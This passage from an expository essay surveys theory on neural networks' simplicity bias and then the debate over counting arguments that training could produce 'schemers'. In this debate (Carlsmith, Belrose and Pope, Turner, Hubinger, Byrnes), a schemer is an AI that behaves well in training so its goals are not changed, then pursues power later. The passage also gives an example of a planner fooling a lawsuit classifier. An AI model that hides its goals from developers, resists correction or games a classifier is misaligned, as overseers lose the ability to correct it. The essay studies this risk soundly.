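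On this account, the output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown key is nearly all noise, even though the program behind it is short. The Game of Life is a simple set of rules for switching cells on a grid on and off. With unlimited time, the best model of its output is those rules, but a learner without the time to simulate every step does better with a model of the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that move across the grid. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a limited learner can acquire more structure than the process that produced the data contains. This counts against the claim that training yields the shortest program that fits the data, because the best model for a learner short of time may be a longer one.

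Epiplexity still doesn't measure how hard a function is for gradient descent to learn. It is defined by the best model that fits within a time budget, and training may never reach that model. Parity, for example, counts as simple because a one-line program predicts every label and fits in almost any time budget. But if a network failed to learn parity, its loss curve would make the same data look like noise.

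### What networks track instead

In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied a network simple enough to read as a logical formula. It has two layers, and the weights in its first layer can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one clause, such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off", and the network outputs 1 if any clause holds. An optional switch reverses all the outputs. The formula's length is the number of times inputs appear in it, which equals the number of non-zero weights in the first layer.

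Copying one input takes a formula of length 1. Parity is far worse. No clause can leave out an input, because the missing input could change the answer, so each row with output 1 needs a clause of its own. The parity of k inputs therefore has length

k × 2^(k−1)

which is 4 for two inputs and 448 for seven. The rule that two inputs are equal is the reverse of their parity, so it also has length 4 and depends on both inputs at once. This may help to explain why an ordinary network never computed that rule in 10^8 random draws, despite its low Lempel-Ziv score.

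Mingard (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that for networks with four inputs, functions with shorter formulas tended to be much more probable under random weights. The probability of parity was about 2 × 10^-11, hundreds of thousands of times lower than the roughly 1.5 × 10^-5 it would have if all 65,536 truth tables were equally likely.

The bias also shows up in training. Mingard trained a network with seven inputs using a random sampling method instead of gradient descent, because the weights can't change gradually. The network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs. It never did better than chance on parities of six or seven inputs, and on the parity of all seven, more training data made its predictions worse.

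More training data can make a network's predictions worse, as parity on four inputs shows. Suppose the network is trained on the first four rows of the parity table, 0110, and learns the shortest formula that fits them. That formula ignores the first two inputs and repeats 0110 down the table, which gets four of the other 12 rows right. After eight rows, 01101001, the shortest formula ignores only the first input and repeats those eight, which gets all the remaining rows wrong.

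Researchers also describe the bias in terms of frequency. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each on some subset of the inputs. Parities on few inputs have low frequency, and parities on many inputs have high frequency. If the function's outputs are 1 and −1, the squares of the weights add up to 1, and the average subset size, weighted by those squares, equals the average sensitivity. A bias toward low sensitivity is therefore also a bias toward low frequency.

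The table compares four functions of seven inputs. The sensitivities, shares and formula lengths follow from the definitions, except the formula length for the random table, which is an approximate figure from Mingard's thesis. The Lempel-Ziv score is the one from the random-network experiments.

| Function | Shortest program | Lempel-Ziv score | Average sensitivity | Share of squared weight on single inputs | Shortest formula |
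|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last input | One line | 21 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority | One line | 70 | 2.2 | 68% | 140 |
| Random lookup table | About the whole table | About 128 | About 3.5 | About 5% | About 128 |
| Parity | One line | 91 | 7 | 0% | 448 |

Parity is about as simple as copying and majority when measured by program length, and much simpler than the random table. But it is more complex than the random table when measured by sensitivity, frequency and formula length. These three measures fit the difficulty that networks have with parity much better than program length does.

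The Lempel-Ziv score falls in between, and partly hides the disagreement on small tables. With seven inputs, parity scores 91, which puts it among the fairly complex functions, so a network that avoids parity still appears to favour compressible tables. Each further input doubles the table but adds only about two words to the Lempel-Ziv count. On larger tables parity would therefore score as simple, and the network's difficulty with it would be more obvious.

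Other experiments support the low-sensitivity account. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions and had them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was larger when the training set was smaller. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) links the errors of networks trained on logical functions to a closely related measure, and reports that certain networks learn terms with few inputs before terms with many. The link was not always close, and one architecture did worse than the measure predicted.

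None of these measures fully substitutes for program length either. The thesis compares tables that repeat the pattern 0100 with tables that repeat 01001. Both compress easily. The 0100 table has a formula of length 2 however many inputs there are, since it depends only on the last two inputs. The formula for the 01001 table grows with the number of inputs, because a pattern of length five doesn't line up with binary counting. Majority has a slightly longer formula than a random table on seven inputs, yet transformers learn majority readily. Formula length also sets only an upper limit on a function's probability under random weights, and parities were much rarer than other functions with formulas of similar length.

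As the tanh networks showed, the bias also depends on the activation function, the operation that a network applies to each sum. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a search for better activation functions. For image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to standard ones such as ReLU. For tabular data, numerical prediction and some algorithmic tasks, the search found activation functions that worked better by favouring more complex functions. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore differ in which functions they learn easily, even though each function's shortest program is the same for both.

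## Theorems linking weights to program length

Program length poorly predicts what ordinary networks learn easily, but several theorems from 2025 and 2026 connect it to a network's weights. Most concern the best possible weights for a task, not the weights that training finds, and some bound one quantity by the other in only one direction. Both limits matter because the argument from Solomonoff induction works only if training is likely to produce short programs.

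### The smallest weights that compute a function

Training often includes weight decay, which favours networks with small weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves that, for one kind of network, how small the weights can be while still computing a function is closely related to the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Musat's network is a looped transformer, which applies a single block of weights repeatedly, whereas an ordinary transformer passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The network gains one blank position of memory after each pass, so it can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size, because real hardware stores weights with limited precision.

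To measure the norm, add up the squares of all the weights and divide by δ². Call the result S. A weight of δ adds 1 to S, a weight of 3δ adds 9, and a weight of zero adds nothing. If S(f) is the smallest value of S among networks of any size that compute f, the theorem is

S(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Half of the proof turns a network into a program. In a network with N non-zero weights, any neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always outputs zero, so we can delete it. This leaves at most about N neurons. We then describe the network by listing the positions and values of its non-zero weights. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, and the values and bookkeeping take a number of bits proportional to S. A fixed program can run any network from such a list, so K(f) is at most about S log₂ S plus a multiple of S. A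 network with a small norm therefore always has a fairly short program.

The other half turns a program into a network. Musat encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large square grid of weights that are nearly all zero. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid with 1,000 non-zero entries has about 2^11,400 possible patterns, so each non-zero weight carries about 11 bits, even though all the non-zero weights have the same value. A small circuit reads the grid entry by entry and copies the pattern into memory, where a fixed simulator of a universal machine decodes the program and runs it. For a long program of K bits, each non-zero weight can carry about log₂ K bits, so the program needs about K / log₂ K non-zero weights.

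If K(f) is one million bits, log₂ K is about 20, so the leading term is about 50,000. This may be far from the true minimum, because the theorem describes only the limit of very long programs. At one million bits, the grid in Musat's construction needs about 375,000 non-zero weights. A better-shaped grid, together with its reading circuit, needs about 160,000 when δ is 1, which is over three times the leading term. Musat's formula puts the grid within 10% of the leading term only when the program has about 10^113 bits.

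The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the function with the shorter program has the smaller minimum norm. Suppose two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits. Their leading terms differ by about five units out of 50,000, while a 1% error in the approximation would be 500 units. The function with the longer program could easily have the smaller minimum norm. A comparison of two goals by program length may well depend on differences this small.

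### What weight decay would achieve at its best

With weight decay, the training objective is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors plus a penalty β × S. Musat compares this with the shortest two-part description of the data, made up of a program and the corrections to its errors. If that description has C bits and β is about log₂ C, the network with the lowest possible objective gives a description of nearly the same length, and the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1 as the task grows more complex. For a description of a million bits, β would be about 20. The result compares only total lengths, so the best network need not compute the same function as the best program.

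Musat also shows that if a network fits n random training examples perfectly, its error rate on new ones is, with high probability, at most about (S log₂ S + a multiple of S) / n. For S = 50,000, S log₂ S is about 780,000, so this limit is uninformative unless n is larger than that.

The theorem concerns the best network among all sizes and weight settings, and Musat points out that it leaves out how training proceeds. A defender can reply that training does move toward small weights, often even without weight decay. Musat cites work that attributes this tendency to random batches, the choice of starting weights and early stopping. On some small tasks, networks trained with weight decay first memorise their training data and only much later switch to a solution that works on new data. These findings make the theorem more relevant to real training, although reaching the smallest weights is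 much harder than moving toward smaller ones.

### Random weights in growing networks

Musat finds that in looped networks, a correspondence between small norms and short programs doesn't imply that random weights favour short programs, even when small weights are more likely than large ones. Suppose we draw all N weights of a network independently from one distribution, which may depend on N, and let N grow without limit. Let μ be the expected number of non-zero weights.

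If μ also grows without limit, networks with a norm below any fixed level become vanishingly rare, because each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to S. If μ instead levels off at a finite number, almost every network is silent, meaning that it never outputs a symbol and never halts. To do either, a network needs some unit with a non-zero weight coming in and a non-zero weight leading out to the output or halting signal. Both weights in such a pair are non-zero with probability (μ/N)², and each of the two signals has at most N pairs, so the probability that a network isn't silent is at most

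2μ² / N

With μ = 100, this is 2% for a network of a million weights and 0.002% for a network of a billion.

The equivalence between norm and program length doesn't extend to the prior. Musat also considers defining a prior without random network weights, by giving each function a prior mass that falls exponentially with its smallest norm. This fails because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, while the mass of each falls only exponentially in K / log₂ K, so the total is infinite.

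Random looped networks could still have a simplicity bias despite this negative result. When μ grows without limit, a network could have a large norm and still compute a simple function, because many of its weights might not affect its output. Musat leaves open which functions such networks compute. The result also doesn't contradict the experiments that found a bias toward compressible tables, because those used small networks of fixed size without loops.

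### Circuit size in residual networks

Networks without loops can't run arbitrary programs, so a theorem about them needs a measure other than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) uses circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function. The networks are ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

The functions here take and return real numbers, so a finite circuit can only approximate them. Jacot measures how quickly the number of gates must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. If it grows as ε^-γ, halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ, which is 4 when γ is 2. Jacot defines a complexity measure from these gate counts and proves that, for γ above 2, an average of any number of functions is at most a constant factor more complex than the functions being averaged. This property, called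 convexity, usually makes a quantity much easier to minimise. The proof approximates the average by sampling many of the functions roughly and a few precisely.

On the network's side, Jacot uses a complexity measure R. A simplified version of it is

R = Σ |θ_i| × (how strongly the output responds to θ_i)

where θ_i is the i-th weight. A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little.

To turn a network into a circuit, Jacot deletes weights at random, except those that contribute most to R, and enlarges the remaining weights so that the average output stays about the same. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections, ignoring constant factors, regardless of the original network's size. To turn circuits into a network, Jacot writes the function as a sum of increasingly fine corrections. A circuit computes each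 correction on a grid of points, and a single ResNet fills in the values between the points and adds up the corrections.

There is a gap between the two bounds because translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. Minimising R therefore guarantees only a circuit whose gate count is at most the square of the smallest possible. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows one with a million. Jacot suspects that a gap this large may arise only when the intermediate steps of the computation are very irregular. The bounds also require that small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the output.

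Circuit size can differ greatly from program length. A circuit has no loops, so a short program that runs for a long time may need a very large circuit. Jacot accepts that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when the running time far exceeds the program's length. Ordinary weight decay also penalises a different quantity from R. Jacot hopes to find a similar measure for which gradient descent provably finds a nearly minimal circuit, but has not yet found one.

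### An objective that charges for program length

A developer could also change what training minimises. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, construct training objectives for transformers that directly charge for description length. The basic form is

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

where h is a setting of the weights, α is a prior over those settings, X is the inputs and Y is the correct labels. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels with the network's help.

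Shaw and colleagues prove that some choices of α are asymptotically optimal. As the transformer gets more layers and memory, the minimum of the objective approaches, to within a constant, the best any program could achieve. To prove this, they build an interpreter for a universal machine into the transformer's weights and write the program in adjustable values placed in front of the input. They give each network built this way a prior probability of 2^-L, where L is the program's length, and all other networks zero.

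Gradient descent can't make small improvements under a prior that gives nearly every network a probability of zero, so Shaw and colleagues prove a second theorem for a smooth prior made of several bell curves. Each bit of the program is a weight of 1 or −1, and the prior puts half of its probability near each value, so each program bit adds one bit to the network's description length. Weights beyond the end of the program can be left undecided and add nothing. The interpreter adds a constant number of bits because all the layers share the same weights, unlike those of a standard transformer.

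They tested the smooth objective on parity, using 100,000 training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. All three networks below had 42 layers and got every training string right:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Bits to describe the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
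| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective strongly favoured the hand-built solution, but training from random weights with the Adam optimiser produced a network whose description was over 3,000 times as long. Plain SGD reached a slightly shorter total, about 2.6 million bits, but it fitted the training labels far worse and did no better than chance on longer strings. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the objective selects the right kind of solution but that standard optimisers fail to find it.

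The same problem appeared when a two-layer network only had to copy four bits, so gradient descent's known difficulty with parity doesn't seem to fully explain it. The learned prior had collapsed into a single broad bell curve, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues didn't try every way of choosing the starting weights, and a better optimiser might succeed. Still, this is fairly direct evidence against assuming that training reaches the shortest description just because the network can represent it and the objective rewards it, and ordinary training doesn't even reward short descriptions explicitly.

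### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a network's complexity by volume instead of by the size of its weights. Let V(ε) be the fraction of weight space where the average loss is within ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Each halving of ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the region takes about λ more bits.

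Suppose a model has one weight w and its excess loss is w². The loss is then within ε of the minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. With 1,000 such weights, each adding its own squared term, λ is 500. If 900 of those weights have no effect, λ drops to 50. λ is therefore half the number of weights when each matters separately, and smaller when some are redundant.

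The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all settings of the weights and gives more influence to those that have predicted well so far. Watanabe proved that its total loss on n independent examples is

n L + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded

where L is the average loss of the best weights on those examples and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. After a million examples, the λ ln n term is about 10,000 bits if λ is 500 and about 1,000 bits if λ is 50.

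Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this loss to Solomonoff's theory. Let Z(z) be the probability that the Bayesian learner gives to the data z, and let M(z) be Solomonoff's probability for output that starts with z. They prove that

−log M(z) ≤ −log Z(z) + constant

for data of any length. Combined with Watanabe's formula, this puts the learning coefficient into an upper limit on Solomonoff's code length.

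The proof builds one machine that imitates the Bayesian learner. The machine uses coin flips to choose a region of weight space, and samples each example from the probabilities given by the weights at the region's centre. It narrows the region as it goes, so that the choice of point within the region changes the log probability of example t by at most 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is about 1.64, so the machine's probability for any string is within a factor of about 5.2 of the learner's. This machine is one of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture, so by the usual regret bound, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the learner's by at most a constant. The constant covers the length of the machine's code, including a description of the network.

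The theorem assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region and that every outcome has at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that a computer can calculate the prior and the model's probabilities to any precision, and that these probabilities change only gradually with the weights. The version with λ further requires independent examples and log probabilities that are analytic functions of the weights, which rules out the sharp corner in a ReLU unit.

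The inequality holds in only one direction. If a network model fits the data well and has a low learning coefficient, the data have a short Solomonoff code, but data with a short code can still have a high learning coefficient in a given model. For example, suppose each example is a string of ten fair coin flips, and the model has a separate adjustable probability for each of the 1,024 possible strings. All but one of these probabilities can vary freely, so λ is about 511. Over a million examples, the Bayesian learner uses thousands more bits than a very short program that treats every flip as fair, because the learner has to find out from the data that all the strings are equally likely.

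The upper limit on P(f) for random networks likewise implies that probable functions have short programs. To conclude that training favours short programs, we would need the converse, that a function with a short program is also easy for the network to produce.

### From programs back to networks

*Proof idea*, a 2025 post by Lucius Bushnaq, sketches a way to get both directions. Bushnaq hoped to show that Bayesian learning on a recurrent network, or on a transformer that feeds its output back in, is a form of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, time and memory. Such networks can run programs, and if a short program leaves many weights unused and free to take any value, many settings of the weights run that program, just as many tapes begin with it.

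Daniel Murfet, who co-authored the learning coefficient theorem, objected in a reply to the post that the conclusion doesn't follow from a network's ability to run programs. If the weights have limited precision, the standard regret bound holds for any prior over them, and it involves program length only if the prior does. If the weights are continuous, the main term in the regret is λ ln n, and the prior affects only a term that stays constant as the data grow. Bushnaq's argument therefore depends on showing that the unused weights create the right prior.

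In *From SLT to AIT* (singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory), Bushnaq (2025) reports that it's hard to keep unused weights from interfering with the computation at every value they might take. As a result, in Bushnaq's attempted constructions, each extra bit of program lowers the guaranteed prior probability by more than a factor of two. If that factor were four, a 100-bit program would have a guaranteed prior probability of only about 2^-200 instead of 2^-100.

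Bushnaq does prove a bound on how well a Bayesian network predicts. Choose any setting of the weights w*, and let C be −log₂ of the fraction of weight space that matches w* on every possible input, to within ε bits of log loss. Over N predictions, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of w* by at most

C + Nε

The proof reuses the mixture argument, replacing a program's prior weight with a volume of weights. If one in every 2^1,000 weight settings matches w* to within 0.001 bits per prediction, then over 100,000 predictions the learner's total loss is at most 1,100 bits more than that of w*. The examples need not be independent, so the bound still holds if the inputs change after training.

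This volume differs from the one that defines the learning coefficient, which includes all weights that do well on average on the training distribution. Two networks that behave identically in training but differently elsewhere both count toward that average-case volume. Bushnaq's C distinguishes them because it requires agreement on every input. C is therefore more relevant to how a system will behave in new situations, but Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate it for real networks.

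Bushnaq then states two conjectures. The first is that an ideal learner using time-limited programs predicts about as well as a Bayesian network, apart from a penalty for describing the network's architecture. The second is that a Bayesian network predicts about as well as the program-based learner, apart from a penalty for building a universal machine inside the network. If both were true, switching from programs to networks would be little more than a change of programming language.

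Bushnaq expects something like the first conjecture to be true, and Troiani and Murfet have since proved a closely related result for the full Solomonoff distribution. The argument from Solomonoff induction to trained networks depends on the second conjecture, which Bushnaq thinks is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Bushnaq's definition of a network includes any family of functions with adjustable parameters, and some of these, such as polynomials of a fixed degree, can't simulate a universal machine. The conjecture might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq couldn't prove it. Musat's silent networks are another reason for caution, though Musat considers networks that grow without limit and Bushnaq considers networks of a fixed size.

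Even a proof of the second conjecture would be about Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. In *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a written discussion of a talk, Bushnaq only tentatively suggests that gradient descent is a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction. *Proof idea* notes that Bayesian learning can do some things that SGD can't, such as learn parity.

| Result | Architecture | Quantities compared | Direction | Which weights |
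|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat, main theorem | Looped transformers with fixed precision | Smallest weight norm and K / log₂ K | Both, in the limit of long programs | Best possible |
| Musat, negative result | The same, growing without limit | Norm and output of random networks | The main theorem doesn't extend to the prior | Random, before training |
| Jacot | ResNets of any size | Response-weighted norm and circuit size | Both, but the gap can square the circuit size | Best possible |
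| Shaw and colleagues, theorems | Transformers with growing depth and memory | Description length and program length | Both, up to a constant, in the limit | Best possible |
| Shaw and colleagues, experiment | 42-layer transformer | Description length from training and by hand | Training's was over 3,000 times as long | Reached by training |
| Troiani and Murfet | Any model that meets their conditions | Loss of a Bayesian learner and Solomonoff code length | A low loss implies a short code, but not the reverse | Averaged over all weights |
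| Bushnaq, bound | Any network with bounded weights | Loss of a Bayesian learner and volume of matching weights | A large volume implies a low loss; the link to programs is a conjecture | Averaged over all weights |

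## Counting arguments about learned goals

Some arguments about the goals of AI systems are based on counting the possible goals instead of comparing program lengths. A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because it occurs in more of the possibilities. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines one such argument for expecting training to produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals.

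A very capable system might know that developers are training it and have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that a single reward covers. The goal might be to fill a desert with statues or to compute as many prime numbers as possible. A huge range of such goals would lead the system to behave well in training, because bad behaviour could prompt the developers to change its goal and good behaviour could later give it the freedom to pursue that goal. A system that isn't scheming in this way gets high reward only if it has a fairly specific goal, such as doing the assigned task.

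In the strict version of the argument, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the systems that get high reward, so we should expect SGD to select a schemer, other things being equal. This treats each goal as equally likely, so if 1,000 goals led to high reward and only ten belonged to non-schemers, the probability of a schemer would be 99%.

The hazy version is only that a system could end up as a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith sets out the strict version without endorsing it. He finds the hazy version more compelling, though he calls it "not especially principled". He also thinks some version of the counting argument underlies most other arguments for expecting schemers.

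### The overfitting objection

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the same reasoning wrongly implies that ordinary networks will overfit, doing well on their training examples but badly on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the counting argument we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

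Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 training problems right. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those gets more than half of the remaining problems right, yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

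Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that overfit, citing an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%, even though many of the overfitted networks lay close to it in weight space.

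Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does nothing like picking at random from the functions that fit the training data. The experiments with random weights also support this conclusion. They also argue that deep learning generalises the way humans want, since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. One commenter objected that when developers see a network generalise badly, they collect more varied data and try again. The success of finished products therefore partly reflects this trial and error, which works only for failures that developers can see.

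### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing we know favours one over another. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. It fails when applied to a die's final orientation in space, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. It can also give any event a probability of 50%, because the event either happens or doesn't.

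They also cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly along the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly over the disc. The word "random" doesn't determine which method to use.

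Counting goals has the same problem. "Build statues" could count as one goal, or as a separate goal for every size and material of statue, and the second choice multiplies the number of schemers. If we instead divide the outcomes into "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets a probability of one half. The strict argument needs a reason to prefer one division over the others but doesn't include one.

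In March 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published a critique inspired by a draft of the essay. Turner had written two papers that used counting arguments to show that optimal policies tend to seek power, but now called such arguments irrelevant. Turner's objection is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. It is that both the overfitting argument and the scheming argument count functions when they should count the weight settings that compute each function. A sound argument would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions.

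Turner argued against the idea that pretraining followed by light training on human feedback will turn language models into schemers. Turner didn't claim that scheming is impossible, and set aside systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Hubinger partly agrees, having said that scheming is unlikely in purely pretrained models and that the main worry is later training.

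Belrose disagreed with Turner's diagnosis and maintained that indifference reasoning is wrong in general, not just when applied to functions. Developers draw the starting weights from a known distribution, so a calculation that uses this distribution doesn't rely on indifference. The difference matters in practice because spreading probability evenly over a large box of possible weights puts nearly all of it far from where training starts.

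### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed in the comments that counting functions is unsound, but replied that counting programs is sound. He posed an exercise in which a learner fits points that lie on a straight line. The faulty argument is that there is only one way to implement the line, but many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger answered that there are also a huge number of ways to implement the line, because one can add comments or other useless bits to its shortest program, and each result counts as another program.

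Suppose we train the network with 128 possible inputs on 64 of them, and a 20-bit program computes the right rule. A memorising program might need 20 bits of instructions, 64 bits to store the training answers and 64 more to specify its outputs on the other inputs, or 148 bits in total. There are 2^64 memorising programs, one for each possible set of outputs on the other inputs. Each has weight 2^-148, so their total weight is 2^-84. The 20-bit program has weight 2^-20, which is 2^64 times as much.

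Assigning even odds to each bit of the program tape produces these weights, as in the coin-flip derivation of the universal prior. Hubinger therefore sees the universal prior as a correct use of indifference that predicts generalisation instead of overfitting. On this view, the overfitting parody fails because it counts the wrong things, and its failure does not undermine a counting argument for scheming that counts programs.

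Such an argument is possible because a schemer can work out the training answers from its goal and its knowledge of how training works, whereas a memorising program has to store them. Steven Byrnes makes this point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, written after the release of GPT-5, and argues that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if the program stops after "is", whatever random bits come next can serve as the goal.

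This repair makes the number of possible goals irrelevant. Suppose a system has a million-bit slot for its goal. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill the slot, but each gets 2^-1,000,000 of the weight, so the two factors cancel. If nearly every filling leads to scheming, the odds depend on the difference between the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal and the number needed for a schemer's extra reasoning. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and the extra reasoning takes 10, schemers have about a million times as much weight as systems with the intended goal. If the extra reasoning takes 40 bits, systems with the intended goal have about a thousand times as much weight as schemers.

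In his version of the argument in the comments, Hubinger also separated counting from simplicity. He assumed that the simplest goal leading to alignment is simpler than the simplest one leading to deception, so only the number of deceptive goals could favour schemers. For example, if each deceptive goal takes ten more bits to specify than the intended goal, deceptive goals have more total weight once there are more than 1,024 of them.

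A commenter pointed out that this assumes only one kind of non-scheming system does well in training. Many other goals might correlate closely enough with reward, and a system that pursued one of them could be safe in practice even if the goal wasn't exactly the intended one. Hubinger agreed, and said the calculation gets harder with more realistic assumptions. He defended the original calculation as the simplest model in which a counting argument is sound and consistent with how networks generalise.

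Byrnes's argument also assumes a powerful system that can already deceive and plan far ahead, so it isn't evidence that training will produce those abilities. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, which counts against schemers, though perhaps only slightly, if the prior penalises running time. He also agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

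### Circuits of fixed size

Belrose found the version about programs even worse than the one about functions. It rests on the assumption that conclusions about Solomonoff induction carry over to gradient descent. But gradient descent searches over the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are all fixed, not over Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) or circuits of varying size. Belrose concludes that none of the universal prior, speed priors or priors over circuits applies.

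Belrose also objected to calling the universal prior indifferent, because no probability distribution can give infinitely many programs the same positive probability. The requirement that programs halt creates a strong preference for short ones. Hubinger replied that the indifference applies to each bit of the tape and that the preference for short programs follows from it. Hubinger describes the derivation correctly, but giving each bit even odds doesn't determine which machine should read the tape. So Belrose is right that the prior contains substantive assumptions, although they lie more in the choice of machine than in the even odds.

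Hubinger replied to the point about fixed circuits that the formalism is easy to adapt to algorithms of fixed size, and that the criticism of the overfitting argument never depended on Solomonoff induction. He conceded that Kolmogorov complexity is "clearly egregiously wrong" about networks in some respects, but said it still captures something important about how they generalise. He considered any formalism acceptable if it was consistent and predicted generalisation.

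Hubinger is right that the argument about useless bits doesn't require programs of different lengths, since counting tapes of a fixed length gives each program the same probability. However, a network's weights don't necessarily behave like free bits on a tape. Bushnaq had trouble designing networks in which unused weights could take any value without disturbing the computation, and networks rarely compute parity despite its short program. Each extra bit of program might therefore divide the share of weight space by much more or less than two, which would change the odds in the examples above.

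Belrose suggested a more realistic prior, the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks with random weights, corrected for the effects of training. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he likes, but that it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose challenged him to produce the argument. Hubinger had already said he would be happy to count over a network's actual weights, but that researchers don't understand that space well enough to do so effectively.

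Both sides therefore accept that counting functions doesn't work, and neither has estimated the share of weight space that schemers occupy. Belrose points out that whether more weight settings lead to scheming than to honest behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer could easily be no. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and said he had become more optimistic about settling the question by experiment.

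They also disagreed about what the original argument was. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compared three kinds of well-behaved model to religious figures. A "Christ" wants the same things as its developers, a "Martin Luther" follows a pointer to what they want, and a "Blaise Pascal" behaves well because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger said there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. He later said that he had always meant to count parameter settings or programs, but Turner replied that "only one" makes no sense on that reading. Reordering the units in a 40-unit layer gives about 8 × 10^47 parameter settings that compute the same function.

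Hubinger replied that the talk was a simplified, high-level presentation. During the talk's question session, he had said that by "model space" he meant either weight space or function space, and that the match between them was "pretty close". This suggests the talk didn't distinguish the two carefully, and the experiments with random weights show how much the distinction matters.

### Whether a network has an algorithm to count

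Hubinger holds that counting arguments should count algorithms instead of functions. Belrose suspects that this view relies on three assumptions, and rejects all of them: that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements, that this algorithm is something like a Turing machine or a logical circuit and not the network itself, and that one can count such algorithms.

For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could be described as checking whether the inputs differ, or as adding them and taking the remainder after division by 2. Both descriptions are correct, but they may have different lengths as programs. One could always use the shortest program for the function, but that would mean counting functions again, with each weighted by its complexity.

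Belrose and Pope similarly reject what they call goal realism, the view that a system has a separate slot for its goal and that the contents of the slot explain its behaviour. They think a trained system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is a description people apply to the resulting behaviour. This matters because the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed limiting the principle of indifference to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If goal realism were true, Huemer's rule might allow spreading probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, which would save the argument for scheming without also predicting overfitting.

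They also argue that a system's explicit internal objective might not be the goal that best describes its behavior. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the planner to find ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than clever plots to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that searching for high scores on an inner objective needn't produce a schemer, but not how often a more capable planner would become one.

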